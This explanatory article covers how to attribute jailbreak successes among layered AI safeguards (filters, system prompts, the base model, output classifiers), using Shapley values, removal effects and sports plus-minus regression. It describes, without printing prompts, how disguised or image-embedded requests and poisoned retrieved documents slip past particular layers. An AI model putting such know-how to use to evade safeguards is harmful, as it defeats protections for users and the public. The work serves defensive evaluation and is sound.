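# Attributing Safety Failures among Layered AI Defenses from Pass-Fail Attack Results

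## Layered defenses and what a pass-fail record shows

Large language models write text in reply to text, and the companies that offer them to the public try to stop them from giving certain kinds of help, such as instructions for making weapons or working code for breaking into computers. These companies usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse such requests, give it standing instructions, and run separate programs that check what users send and what the model returns. Security engineers call this defense in depth. Every safeguard misses some attacks, and the companies hope the next one will catch them.

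Testers probe these arrangements with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get an answer the system would normally refuse. Most tests end in a count of how many attacks were tried and how many succeeded, which describes the arrangement as a whole. A developer deciding what to repair, or an auditor asking which safeguard a safety claim rests on, needs to know how much each part contributed. Sports statisticians have a similar problem, since a basketball score depends on all five players on the court, and their methods are one candidate for dividing the credit here.

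### One request, four layers

A layer is any part of a deployment that can stop a harmful answer. A typical deployment has four: an input filter, a system prompt, the base model and an output classifier.

A user's request goes first to the input filter. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a hypothetical developer. It runs on every request, rejects those it classifies as harmful, and logs each incident. Because it runs before there is an answer, it can check only the user's text, so a request that appears harmless until it is answered will get past it.

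Whatever passes the filter goes to the base model, meaning the language model together with the refusals it learned in safety training. The base model also receives the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the operator places before the user's words. The system prompt is an unusual layer because it cannot block anything itself and can only influence what the base model writes. The base model can refuse, comply, or do something in between.

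The last defense is the output classifier. In the deployment that Clymer and colleagues describe, it reads the request and the answer together and blocks harmful answers before they reach the user. Some output classifiers have read only the answer, so they could miss harm that is plain only when the answer is read with the request. The AI company Anthropic had this problem with its first generation of classifiers, which checked inputs and outputs separately. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both together. Successful jailbreaks by human testers fell by more than half, and computing costs rose by 50%.

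Real deployments follow this outline loosely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes how the company guards that model against misuse for cyberattacks. A probe, which is a small detector that needs little compute, screens all traffic by reading the numbers that the base model computes internally as it processes the conversation. The probe passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separately trained language model, and the outputs of the two together determine whether to block. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which replies in Fable's place.

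Two details of this design complicate attribution. The probe reads the base model's internal state, so a new base model needs a new probe, and these two layers tend to change on the same day. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar practice at the competitor OpenAI, which trains and tunes its own detectors of this kind separately for each model. The fallback also makes it unclear what counts as a block, because the user still gets an answer and whether the attack failed depends on what the weaker model writes.

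Attack tests also don't measure how often a layer blocks harmless requests. When the earlier Fable 5 went on sale, it blocked almost all biology questions and diverted them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier later cut these diversions by about 85%. A test made up only of harmful requests would not show that improvement, and it would give a perfect score to a classifier that blocked everything.

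### Two kinds of record

A configuration is the set of layers, versions and settings in force at the time of an attack. A breach is an attack that ends with a harmful answer reaching the user. The breach rate, which most papers call the attack success rate, is breaches divided by attempts. A layer's pass rate is the share of attacks reaching it that it lets through. Most of the difficulty lies in inferring the pass rates of single layers from the breach rate of a whole configuration.

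How hard it is to attribute a safety failure to a particular layer depends on what the testers recorded. Some testers log which layer blocked each attack, while others record only the end-to-end result, "breach" or "no breach".

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes an end-to-end benchmark built for the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark tests each system only through its prompt interface and assumes no access to safety classifiers, system prompts or hidden settings. It labels each response violating or non-violating. Across eight open-weight models, the share of violating responses rose from 11.08% on plain harmful prompts to 18.65% under attack. The same test can run on a bare model or on a model with filters around it. Maple and colleagues expect the filtered systems to do better, but the results would not show which filter was responsible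 for any improvement.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, four private firms attacked the system through a special interface that gave them feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards, which OpenAI says goes beyond what ordinary product access allows. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, instead reported a single score. The safeguarded system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, against 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That score counts both outright blocks and "soft" refusals, which are replies that a panel of models judged to contain no real answer. Some of the 17-point gain may come from better refusal training and some from the monitors around the model, but nobody can tell from the score how much each contributed.

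The trouble with end-to-end results goes deeper than missing detail, because the two outcomes carry different information. A breach means that every layer in the configuration let the attack through, so it counts equally against all of them. A block needs only one layer to work. The other layers may have been about to stop the same attack, or they may have been useless against it, and the result is identical either way. So neither outcome, taken alone, ranks the layers. (Both also depend on someone having judged the answer correctly, which graders do not always do.)

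A log is better, but it also has gaps. When the input filter rejects a request, the base model never receives it, so the log can't show whether the base model would have refused. The filter gets full credit for stopping an attack that might have failed anyway. The system prompt never appears in the log because it produces no verdicts, so a refusal it caused looks like any other refusal.

### An invented deployment

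Suppose testers send 1,000 attacks at a base model with no added defenses, and 500 succeed. The operator can add three layers: a system prompt (S), which multiplies the number of breaches by 0.8, an input filter (F), which multiplies it by 0.4, and an output classifier (C), which multiplies it by 0.25. Suppose too that the layers work independently, so that F's chance of missing an attack is the same whether or not C would have caught it. Real layers often miss the same attacks, but assuming independence keeps the arithmetic simple. Each layer can be on or off, so there are eight configurations.

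| Configuration | Layers added to the base model | Calculation | Breaches per 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1,000 × 0.5 | 500 |
| S | system prompt | 500 × 0.8 | 400 |
| F | input filter | 500 × 0.4 | 200 |
| C | output classifier | 500 × 0.25 | 125 |
| SF | system prompt, input filter | 500 × 0.8 × 0.4 | 160 |
| SC | system prompt, output classifier | 500 × 0.8 × 0.25 | 100 |
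| FC | input filter, output classifier | 500 × 0.4 × 0.25 | 50 |
| SFC | all three | 500 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25 | 40 |

With all three layers on, a complete log would show that the input filter rejects 600 of the 1,000 attacks. The base model, under its system prompt, refuses 240 of the remaining 400. The output classifier blocks 120 of the 160 harmful answers that result, and the other 40 reach the user. The output classifier has the lowest pass rate of the three layers, but ranking them by number of blocks would put it last because few attacks reach it.

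An analyst with the log can correct for this by dividing the number of attacks that left each stage by the number that entered it. The filter passed 400 of 1,000 (0.4), the base model under its system prompt passed 160 of 400 (0.4), and the classifier passed 40 of 160 (0.25). The second rate is the product of the base model's 0.5 and the system prompt's 0.8, which a log of blocks cannot separate. An analyst with only the end-to-end record knows just that 40 of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

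The multipliers also apply only to the attacks that produced them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does similar arithmetic with assumed detection rates. For one class of attack, 40% get past the model alone, and 6% get past the model with an input classifier and an output filter added. For another class, the harmful text is in a retrieved document that the input classifier never receives, and adding that classifier lowers the figure only from 80% to 76%. Measured differences can be even larger. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one filter blocked every attack of one class and none from two others.

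### Missing rows

An analyst with the whole table could find the multipliers by division. In practice, the analyst has only a few noisy rows from which to estimate them.

Published results tend to supply only one or two of the table's rows. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on plainly harmful requests with its production classifiers off, once with no system prompt and once on its consumer site with a nearly final version of the site's system prompt. Harmful responses fell from 5.33% (row "None") to 0.47% (row "S"), a multiplier of about 0.09. For the same company's Claude Opus 5, they fell from 3.66% to 1.46%, a multiplier of 0.4. The two models may respond differently to instructions, or the instructions may have differed. Two rows per model are not enough to tell which, and neither pair provides evidence about the classifiers.

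Anthropic reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with its first generation of classifiers on. The input and output classifiers together therefore multiplied the success rate by about 0.05, but these two figures don't show how much each classifier contributed.

A pass-fail record sometimes lacks a row because the test would have taken too much work. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) aims to attribute protection to particular defenses, and one of its test systems ran on Google's Gemini. To isolate the model's own safety training, the researchers would have had to switch off the production filters. They judged that the evidence wasn't worth the engineering work and left the test for later.

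Results from other people's tests can't reliably fill the gaps in a pass-fail record. For example, OpenAI ran a fixed set of jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra alone, with its production safeguards off, and the model refused 97.3% of those in the high-risk biology category. SecureBio's figure for the safeguarded system was 82.9%, but the two tests used different requests and different scoring. Comparing them directly would imply that the safeguards made matters much worse, which is almost certainly false.

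Suppose the analyst of the invented deployment has only the rows "None" and "SFC", both from the same attacks. Breaches fell from 500 to 40, so the product of the three multipliers is 0.08. The true values of 0.8 for S, 0.4 for F and 0.25 for C give that product, but so do 0.25 for S, 0.8 for F and 0.4 for C, which would make the system prompt the strongest layer instead of the weakest. More attacks would give a more precise estimate of the product, but only rows with some layers on and others off can show which set of values is correct.

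Even the right rows may not be enough, because chance can hide a defense's effect. The rows "FC" and "SFC" differ only in the system prompt, and their expected counts of 50 and 40 breaches give its multiplier of 0.8 exactly. But if each configuration faced its own fresh sample of 1,000 attacks, chance would typically move each count by six or seven. The difference of 10 would have a standard deviation of about 9, and about one time in seven the configuration with the system prompt would have at least as many breaches as the one without it. Between "None" and "S", the same system prompt prevents 100 breaches, with a standard deviation of about 22, so chance would almost never hide its effect. Whether its contribution is then 100 breaches or 10 depends on how one defines credit. The system prompt's effect is clearest with both filters off, but that is the test operators have the most reason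 to avoid running on a live product.

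## What it means to credit or blame a layer

Even with every row of that table, free of noise, an analyst could give several answers for how much the input filter contributes. Together the system prompt (S), input filter (F) and output classifier (C) prevent 460 of the bare model's 500 breaches. F's part is 600, 60, 300 or 172.5, depending on the definition of credit. Each number is the correct answer to a different question, and it is a mistake to use one where the question calls for another.

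### First blocks and removals

If each block in the log is credited to the layer that made it, F gets 600 blocks, the model under its prompt gets 240, and C gets 120. This first-blocker credit depends heavily on the order of the layers. F comes first here, but an operator could instead run it alongside the base model and consult its verdict last. The model would then refuse 600 attacks, C would block 300 of the remaining 400, and F would get credit for only 60. F would be as good a filter as before, and the same 40 attacks would get through.

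A layer's removal effect is the number of extra breaches that occur when the operator switches off only that layer. Without F, breaches rise from 40 to 100, so its removal effect is 60. The 600 attacks that F used to reject now reach the base model, which refuses 300 on its own. S causes it to refuse another 60. C blocks 180 of the remaining 240 harmful answers, and 60 reach the user. The rest of the system therefore stops 540 of the 600 attacks that F used to block.

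Researchers usually measure a layer's contribution by removing or isolating it. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) reports this approach for 16 of the 19 layered defenses in its sample, which are designed to stop prompt injection (attacks that plant instructions in material a model processes). The result can depend on what counts as switching a layer off.

The removal effects of S and C are 10 and 120. With F's 60, they add up to 190, but the layers together prevent 460 breaches. The other 270 are attacks that at least two of the three layers would have stopped, so removing any single layer lets none of them through. An operator who overlooks these attacks can badly underestimate the effect of removing two layers. Removing both F and C raises the number of breaches from 40 to 400, an increase of 360, whereas adding their separate removal effects gives only 180.

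Testing each layer alone on the bare model errs in the other direction. S alone prevents 100 breaches, F alone 300 and C alone 375, for a total of 775. This total counts each attack once for every layer that would have stopped it.

In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) measured how much a layer's contribution depends on the other layers in a working system. The system answers questions about UK building rules from a library of documents, and the attacker plants false documents in the library. One defensive layer drops documents of unknown origin, a second checks the system's stored facts against a trusted list, and a third withholds any answer it cannot confirm from the cited evidence. He (2026) tested all eight combinations of layers and recorded the share of attacked questions that the system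 still answered correctly. The document filter raised that share by 43.5 percentage points when it was the only layer, and by 9.7 points when the other two were on.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value is a compromise between the removal effect and the solo effect. If we add the layers to the base model one at a time, we can credit each layer with the breaches it prevents when added. That credit depends on which layers are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. The invented deployment has six possible orders.

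| Order of adding | Credit to S | Credit to F | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, F, C | 100 | 240 | 120 |
| S, C, F | 100 | 60 | 300 |
| F, S, C | 40 | 300 | 120 |
| F, C, S | 10 | 300 | 150 |
| C, S, F | 25 | 60 | 375 |
| C, F, S | 10 | 75 | 375 |
| Average | 47.5 | 172.5 | 240 |

Each row adds up to 460, so the averages do too. The general formula groups together the orders in which the same layers come first. Write v(T) for the breaches that a set of layers T prevents beyond the base model, and n for the number of layers. The value of layer i is then

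φ(i) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ],

where the sum runs over every set T that leaves out i, and |T| is the number of layers in T. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the layers of T come before i. With three layers it is 1/3 when T is empty, 1/6 when T holds one layer and 1/3 when T holds two. For F this gives 300/3 + 240/6 + 75/6 + 60/3 = 172.5.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to work out what a player could expect from taking part in a game. He showed that only one rule for assigning shares satisfies three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* calls them efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total and players who never affect the result to get nothing. Symmetry requires each player's share to stay the same when the players are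 relabeled. Linearity requires a player's value in two games combined to be the sum of its values in each.

These axioms are attractive for dividing a fixed sum, but an operator can't use them to decide which configurations matter. The first term in F's 172.5 is 100, and it comes from adding F to a model with no other defenses, a deployment the operator may never intend to run.

Credit also depends on the starting point. The figures above start from the base model and divide only what the other layers add. An analyst who also wants to credit the model's safety training has to start from a model that never refuses, which would allow 1,000 breaches. If the model and its prompt are counted as one layer, the same averaging gives 285 to F, 285 to the model and 390 to C. F's credit rises from 172.5 to 285 even though the deployment has not changed.

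The choice of outcome also affects how much credit each layer gets. Averaging the effects reported in He's thesis over all orders of adding the layers credits the document filter with 26.8 points of accuracy, the fact check with 0.2 and the answer check with minus 52.4. The answer check's credit is negative because every configuration that included it refused 69% to 80% of the attacked questions, and the accuracy score counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Yet all of those configurations met the thesis's target for attack success, since a refused question can't return the attacker's false value.

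Computing the Shapley value also requires a result for every combination of layers, which means eight configurations for three layers and 1,024 for ten. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, apply the formula to attacks instead of layers to estimate how useful each kind of jailbreak is as material for making a model safer. They test only a sample of combinations and fit a model to predict the results for the rest. They also warn that the attacks with the highest individual values need not form the best set, because two of them may expose the same weakness. Similarly, two filters that catch the same attacks can both score well, even though either would work better paired with a weaker filter that catches different attacks.

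### Matching the measure to the decision

| Measure | S | F | C | Total | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-blocker credit | within the model's 240 | 600 | 120 | 960 | Where does the deployment stop attacks? |
| Removal effect | 10 | 60 | 120 | 190 | What would dropping this layer cost? |
| Solo effect | 100 | 300 | 375 | 775 | What would this layer add to a bare model? |
| Shapley value | 47.5 | 172.5 | 240 | 460 | How should the layers share the credit? |

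An operator deciding whether to drop a layer needs to know its removal effect, measured in the running configuration. If F is expensive or blocks too many harmless requests, the operator has to weigh that against the 60 more breaches per 1,000 attacks that would occur without it. The 600 blocks in the log are irrelevant to that decision.

A buyer needs to know how many more breaches a layer would prevent when added to the layers already in place. F would prevent 240 breaches for an operator who has only a system prompt, and 60 for one who already has S and C. A vendor that tests F on an unguarded model can truthfully advertise 300 prevented breaches, which is more than either operator would get.

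The Shapley value suits cases where people have to split a whole, such as dividing a safety budget among the teams that maintain the layers. It's a poor guide to removal, because it gives F 112.5 more breaches than would follow from switching F off. First-blocker counts are useful for planning capacity, since each request that F rejects is one that the base model doesn't have to process. (A regression coefficient, which estimates a layer's effect with the other layers held fixed, is one more definition of credit.)

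### One breach, one block

Incident reviews usually start from a single event. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) calls responsibility "forward" when it concerns everything that could happen and "backward" when it concerns one course of events that did happen. The measures so far are forward, since they describe what layers do across many attacks. A layer with an excellent record can still be the one that let a particular attack through.

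The simplest backward test is the but-for test from law, under which a layer's behavior is a cause of the outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In a breach, every layer that could have stopped the attack is a but-for cause, so a reviewer using this test will find all of those layers responsible.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses a similar problem in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. The method reruns a failed task many times, resampling one step at a time to see whether the failure goes away. When a failure happens only if two steps both go wrong, fixing either one prevents it, so each seems fully to blame and their effects add up to about 2. The Shapley value gives each step half the blame. On a simulated task with a known answer, Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two faulty steps and about zero for a third, harmless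 one. By the same reasoning, three layers that all missed an attack would each get a third of the blame, which gives a developer no basis for choosing which one to repair.

The but-for test can fail to identify any cause of a block. If F and C would each have stopped an attack, removing either one alone leaves it stopped, so neither counts as a cause. Legal theorists have an alternative, the NESS test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares with Halpern's own account of causation. Under the NESS test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. F and C both qualify, since each was enough by itself to stop the attack.

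Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* turns the yes-or-no question of whether something caused an outcome into a degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the possible cause. In their main example, an election, if a candidate wins 6 to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so N is 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6.

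If k layers would each have blocked an attack, any one of them is decisive only when the other k − 1 fail, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/k. A layer that would have missed the attack has a degree of 0.

Adding up these fractions gives the Shapley value. The Shapley value is linear, so an analyst can treat each attack as a separate game, in which the layers that would have stopped the attack share the credit equally. Consider the 500 attacks that the bare model would have answered. For 60 of them, only F would have stopped the attack. F and exactly one other layer would each have stopped another 195, and all three layers would each have stopped another 45. F's credit is therefore 60 + 195/2 + 45/3 = 172.5. The removal effect counts only the 60 attacks that no other layer would have stopped, while the solo effect counts all 300 that F would have stopped.

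Chockler and Halpern acknowledge limits in their measure of responsibility. A voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have degree 1, although the second may reasonably feel less responsible, and they concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Similarly, a layer that guarded the model alone and a layer that failed alongside three others both get degree 1 for a breach. The measure also ignores the size of each contribution. If one person puts 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can hold only 999, and another adds 100 and it collapses, both have the same degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern suggest attaching weights to the causes, but someone would have to choose them.

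A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows k, since even a full log stops at the first block. For cases of uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern have a second measure, the degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what someone believes before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have blame 1/10.

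An analyst can average in the same way over what the later layers might have done. Suppose again that the layers work independently, and count the model and its prompt as one layer. When F rejects an attack, there is a 10% chance that neither of the other layers would have stopped it, a 45% chance that exactly one would have, and a 45% chance that both would have. F's expected degree of responsibility is therefore 0.1 + 0.45/2 + 0.45/3 = 0.475. Over 600 blocks this comes to 285, which matches the Shapley calculation that included the base model. If F and C tend to catch the same attacks, the true figure will be lower, and an analyst could not tell this from the log.

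Researchers also disagree about whether acting first should count. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If the analyst's model records only who threw, each has degree 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit, Suzy's throw is the only cause and Billy's degree is 0. A production log resembles the second model, because processing stops at the first layer that blocks the attack. Baier and colleagues object to giving all the responsibility to whoever acted first. In their example, two assassins shoot at the same moment, each unaware of the other, and a court would hold both responsible whichever bullet landed first. (Their theory is about agents who can plan and choose, which a filter can't, so "responsible" is only shorthand here.) Equal treatment seems right for sharing credit among layers, because the fact that F acted first is no evidence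 that C would have missed the attack.

### Blame as falling short

None of these definitions includes a standard for how well a layer should have performed. A developer may have accepted a certain pass rate when installing a filter, and blame can then mean the harm that results when a layer does worse than expected.

Suppose the acceptance tests set standard pass rates of 0.3 for F and 0.2 for C, but the rates in use are 0.4 and 0.25, while S meets its standard. If both F and C had met their standards, there would have been 24 breaches (500 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2) instead of 40. Bringing F alone up to standard would prevent 10 breaches, and bringing C alone up to standard would prevent 8. These add up to 18, but bringing both up to standard would prevent only 16.

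Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study this problem for teams of decision makers and measure the shortfall from the best result the team could have achieved. They confirm that blaming each member for what it alone could have put right can assign too much blame in total. The Shapley value avoids this, and in the example it assigns 9 breaches to F and 7 to C. But in the team problems they study, where one member's best choice can depend on what the others do, the Shapley value can assign a member more blame for improving. This can't happen with the fixed multipliers used here, since F's blame always falls as its pass rate falls, but it could happen where layers respond to one another.

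They also propose that nobody should receive more blame merely because the investigator is unsure how the parties behaved. This rule seems sensible for pass-fail records, where an analyst often has only a range for each layer's pass rate.

The choice of standard matters too. If layers are judged against what their vendors promised, a vendor can avoid blame by promising little. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) instead compares what happened with the lowest probability of harm that the parties could have achieved. In its example, two cars approach a snowy junction, neither driver brakes, and they crash. Braking would have stopped the first car with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 0.12 (0.2 × 0.6), which leaves 0.88 of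 the blame to share out. Shapley averaging assigns 0.64 to the first car and 0.24 to the second, because the first was better able to prevent the crash.

On this view, an input filter deserves no blame for an attack in a retrieved document it never receives, because it could not have caught the attack under any setting. The drawback is that assigning blame this way requires knowing what the best possible filter would do.

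A single breach is very weak evidence of a shortfall by either standard. A filter with a promised pass rate of 0.3 will let through about 300 of every 1,000 attacks even when it works as promised.

### A guardrail's share of the refusals

An experiment in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, August 2026) shows how far apart these definitions can be on real models. The researchers placed WildGuard, a text-only input filter, in front of two open-weight models that accept both text and images. When the filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed refusal message and the model never runs. The researchers therefore counted the filter's blocks by searching for that exact message, and used another AI model to judge which of the remaining answers were refusals. The filter's share is its blocks divided by all the system's refusals.

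Each test cell used 100 harmful prompts, and the guard's input varied across three settings. In one, the request was in an image and the guard received only placeholder text. In another, the guard received a disguised request exactly as the attacker sent it. In the last, the guard received the plain request behind the disguise, while the model still received the disguised version.

| What the guard received | Guard's blocks per 100 | Model's own refusals per 100 | Guard's share of refusals |
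|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The guard was the same throughout. An attacker can cause the first two situations, but the last can happen only in a test, because a deployed filter has no access to the plain request. A tester can easily give the filter the plain request by mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used benchmark stores the plain request and the attacker's version side by side, without marking which is which. They had chosen this analysis after collecting their first data, so they then registered two predictions for 20 new cells, and both held.

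They warn that the guard's share describes how a system's refusals are divided up and does not measure how much harm the guard prevented. In their counts, the guard blocked all 100 harmful plain-text requests on both models, for a share of 100% each time. Without the guard, InternVL3 would have answered only 5 of those requests harmfully and Pixtral 45, so the same number of blocks prevented far more breaches on Pixtral. With disguised requests, the guard's 28 to 30 blocks lowered the breach count by 9 to 20.

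First-blocker credit and removal effect differ here, as they do in the invented deployment, and the size of the gap depends on the model behind the guard. Zhang and colleagues could measure the gap only because they also ran each model without a guard.

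## How sports statisticians separate teammates' contributions

Basketball teams play with five players, so an analyst can't remove one to see what changes and has to work from the lineups coaches chose. The usual method is a regression called regularized adjusted plus-minus, which developed from a much cruder statistic.

### Raw plus-minus

A player's plus-minus is the number of points his team scored while he was playing, minus the number its opponents scored. Hockey has used it, with goals in place of points, for more than fifty years. It is easy to compute and can reflect useful work that isn't recorded as a goal or an assist. Its flaw is that it also depends on how good the player's teammates are.

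*Lecture 4*, from a university statistics course, gives figures for the 2024–25 season of the NBA, North America's main basketball league. Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, that season's most valuable player, came first at +888. His Oklahoma City teammates Luguentz Dort and Isaiah Joe came second and third, at +561 and +552. Joe's figure probably owes a lot to his teammates, since he mostly came off the bench and a team is unlikely to use the league's third-best player that way. An output classifier that only ever ran behind a strong input filter would have the same advantage, because its deployments would show few breaches regardless of its own performance.

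### Adjusted plus-minus

*Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win*, by the economist Rosenbaum (2004), was the first detailed public account of a correction. His ratings resembled a private system by Jeff Sagarin and Wayne Winston, for which the Dallas Mavericks reportedly paid more than $100,000 a year.

Rosenbaum cut two seasons into stints, which are stretches of play without a substitution. Each season had more than 60,000. For every stint he took the home team's scoring margin per 100 possessions (a possession is one team's turn with the ball). He coded each player as +1 if he was playing for the home team, −1 if he was playing for the away team and 0 if he was not playing. The model is

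home margin = home advantage + ratings of the five home players − ratings of the five away players + error.

Least squares then finds the ratings that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.

This example uses a made-up league small enough to solve by hand. Each team has two players, every stint lasts 100 possessions, and there is no luck or home advantage. R stands for any player from a reference pool, all of whom are rated zero by definition.

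| Stint | Home pair | Away pair | A | B | C | D | Home margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | C, D | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +8 |
| 2 | C, R | A, B | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −6 |
| 3 | A, R | D, R | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +12 |
| 4 | B, R | D, R | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +2 |

Adding stints 1 and 2 cancels A, B and C and leaves −D = 2, so D's rating is −2. Stint 3 then gives A a rating of 10, stint 4 gives B a rating of 0, and stint 2 gives C a rating of 4. The raw plus-minus totals are 26 for A, 16 for B, −14 for C and −22 for D. B's total is far higher than C's even though B is the weaker player, because B spent two of three stints beside A, while C played only against the two of them.

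C's rating means that a team would do 4 points better per 100 possessions if C replaced a reference player and everyone else stayed the same. Rosenbaum calls this "holding the other players constant."

Ratings fitted to real data also need a reference pool. When a stint has five rated players on each side, their codes add up to zero, so adding the same number to every player's rating changes no prediction. Least squares then has infinitely many equally good solutions, and only the differences between players are meaningful. Rosenbaum pooled everyone who had played under 250 minutes and rated the other players relative to that pool.

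### Why least squares ratings are unstable

Rosenbaum's list ranked Kevin Garnett first, at 19.3 points better than the average player. Most of the expected stars were near the top, but so were several players few people would have named. Six of these had standard errors of 4.3 to 6.3 points, and he thought their high ratings could mostly be chance. The least squares ratings in *Lecture 4*, which count every stint equally regardless of length, have the same problem twenty years later. Their top three are Tobias Harris, Mouhamed Gueye and Devin Carter, and Gilgeous-Alexander is outside the top ten.

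Teammates' contributions are hard to separate partly because coaches keep the same players together. Suppose two teammates each play 100 equal stints, 98 of them with each other. The shared stints show how good they are as a pair, but only the four stints that one played without the other, two for each player, show which of them is better. Even if the analyst knew everyone else's rating exactly, the standard error of the difference between the two players' ratings would be about ten times that of the sum.

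*Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression* (Macdonald, 2012) gives two examples from the NHL, the North American hockey league. The twins Henrik and Daniel Sedin were almost always on the ice together, so it is hard to separate their contributions with a regression. If they had never been apart, least squares would have had no unique solution. Pavel Datsyuk, one of the league's best forwards, spent 90% of his power-play time (when a penalty leaves the other team short of players) with Nicklas Lidstrom. For power plays, least squares rated Lidstrom's offense at about 4 goals per hour and Datsyuk's below zero. Because so little of the data separates them, an error that raises one player's rating lowers the other's.

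Sill (2010) argues in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing* that shared minutes are only part of the problem. Least squares has to estimate a rating for nearly every player in the league from very noisy data, so it fits the noise as well as the players' real effects. He compares this to a rookie who makes 67% of his shots in his first five games. That figure fits the data so far perfectly, but it would be an unreasonable prediction for the other 77 games.

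### The ridge penalty

Sill's remedy was ridge regression, which adds a cost for large ratings. It minimizes the squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared ratings, where λ is a number the analyst chooses. The solution is

ratings = (X'X + λI)⁻¹X'y.

X is the table of codes with one row per stint, X' is the same table with rows and columns swapped, y is the list of margins, and I is a matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. X'y is the list of raw plus-minus totals, which are 26, 16, −14 and −22 in the made-up league. The diagonal of X'X counts each player's stints, and each other entry counts the stints two players spent as teammates minus those they spent as opponents. When λ is zero, the formula is ordinary least squares, which corrects the raw totals for each player's teammates and opponents.

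Adding λ to the diagonal has the same effect as giving every player λ extra tied stints, played only with and against reference players. The next table uses λ = 1. Its last two columns show what happens if A and B make one more three-point shot in stint 1, raising the margin from 8 to 11.

| Player | Raw plus-minus | Least squares | Ridge | Least squares, extra shot | Ridge, extra shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
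| A | 26 | 10 | 4.8 | 7 | 4.9 |
| B | 16 | 0 | −0.2 | −3 | −0.1 |
| C | −14 | 4 | −0.6 | −2 | −1.3 |
| D | −22 | −2 | −3.1 | −5 | −3.5 |

The extra shot moves C's least squares rating by 6 points and C's ridge rating by 0.7. That steadiness has a price. Before the extra shot there was no luck in the data, so least squares was exactly right, and ridge wrongly put C below B. Statisticians call this kind of error bias, and they accept it when it costs less than the noise it removes. (The penalty shrinks the ratings as a group, which is why a single one, like D's, can move away from zero.)

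Ridge regression gives the same ratings as a Bayesian analysis that assumes, before seeing any games, that players' true ratings follow a bell curve centered on zero, and then updates on the data. λ is then the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the bell curve, so an analyst who expects players to differ little should choose a large λ.

Players who hardly appear in the data keep ratings close to those the curve gave them. Jacobs (2026) found this in *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era*, which reconstructs lineups from video of 2,179 old games. The players with the fewest possessions all had ratings near zero with almost identical margins of error, and he warns that these ratings don't indicate how good the players were. A rating near zero can mean that a player was average or that the data barely cover him.

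### Sill's test on unseen games

Sill chose the λ that gave the smallest average error when predicting games left out of the fit. He had three seasons of data and set aside the games of March and April 2009 for a final test. He split that season's earlier games into ten parts. For each candidate λ, he predicted each part using ratings fitted on the other nine, plus the two previous seasons when he used them.

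He predicted each game by taking the lineups that actually played, predicting the margin of each stint from the ratings, and adding up those margins. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a typical miss in points, for the final test.

| Method | Seasons of data | Typical miss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the average home win margin every time | none | 12.58 | 0% |
| Least squares | 1 | 12.76 | below 0% |
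| Least squares | 3 | 12.01 | 8.8% |
| Ridge | 1 | 11.54 | 15.9% |
| Ridge | 3 | 11.47 | 16.9% |

With one season of data, least squares did worse than ignoring the players. Sill's claim that ridge nearly doubles accuracy refers to the variance explained, which rose from 8.8% to 16.9%. The typical error fell by only about half a point, or 4.5%.
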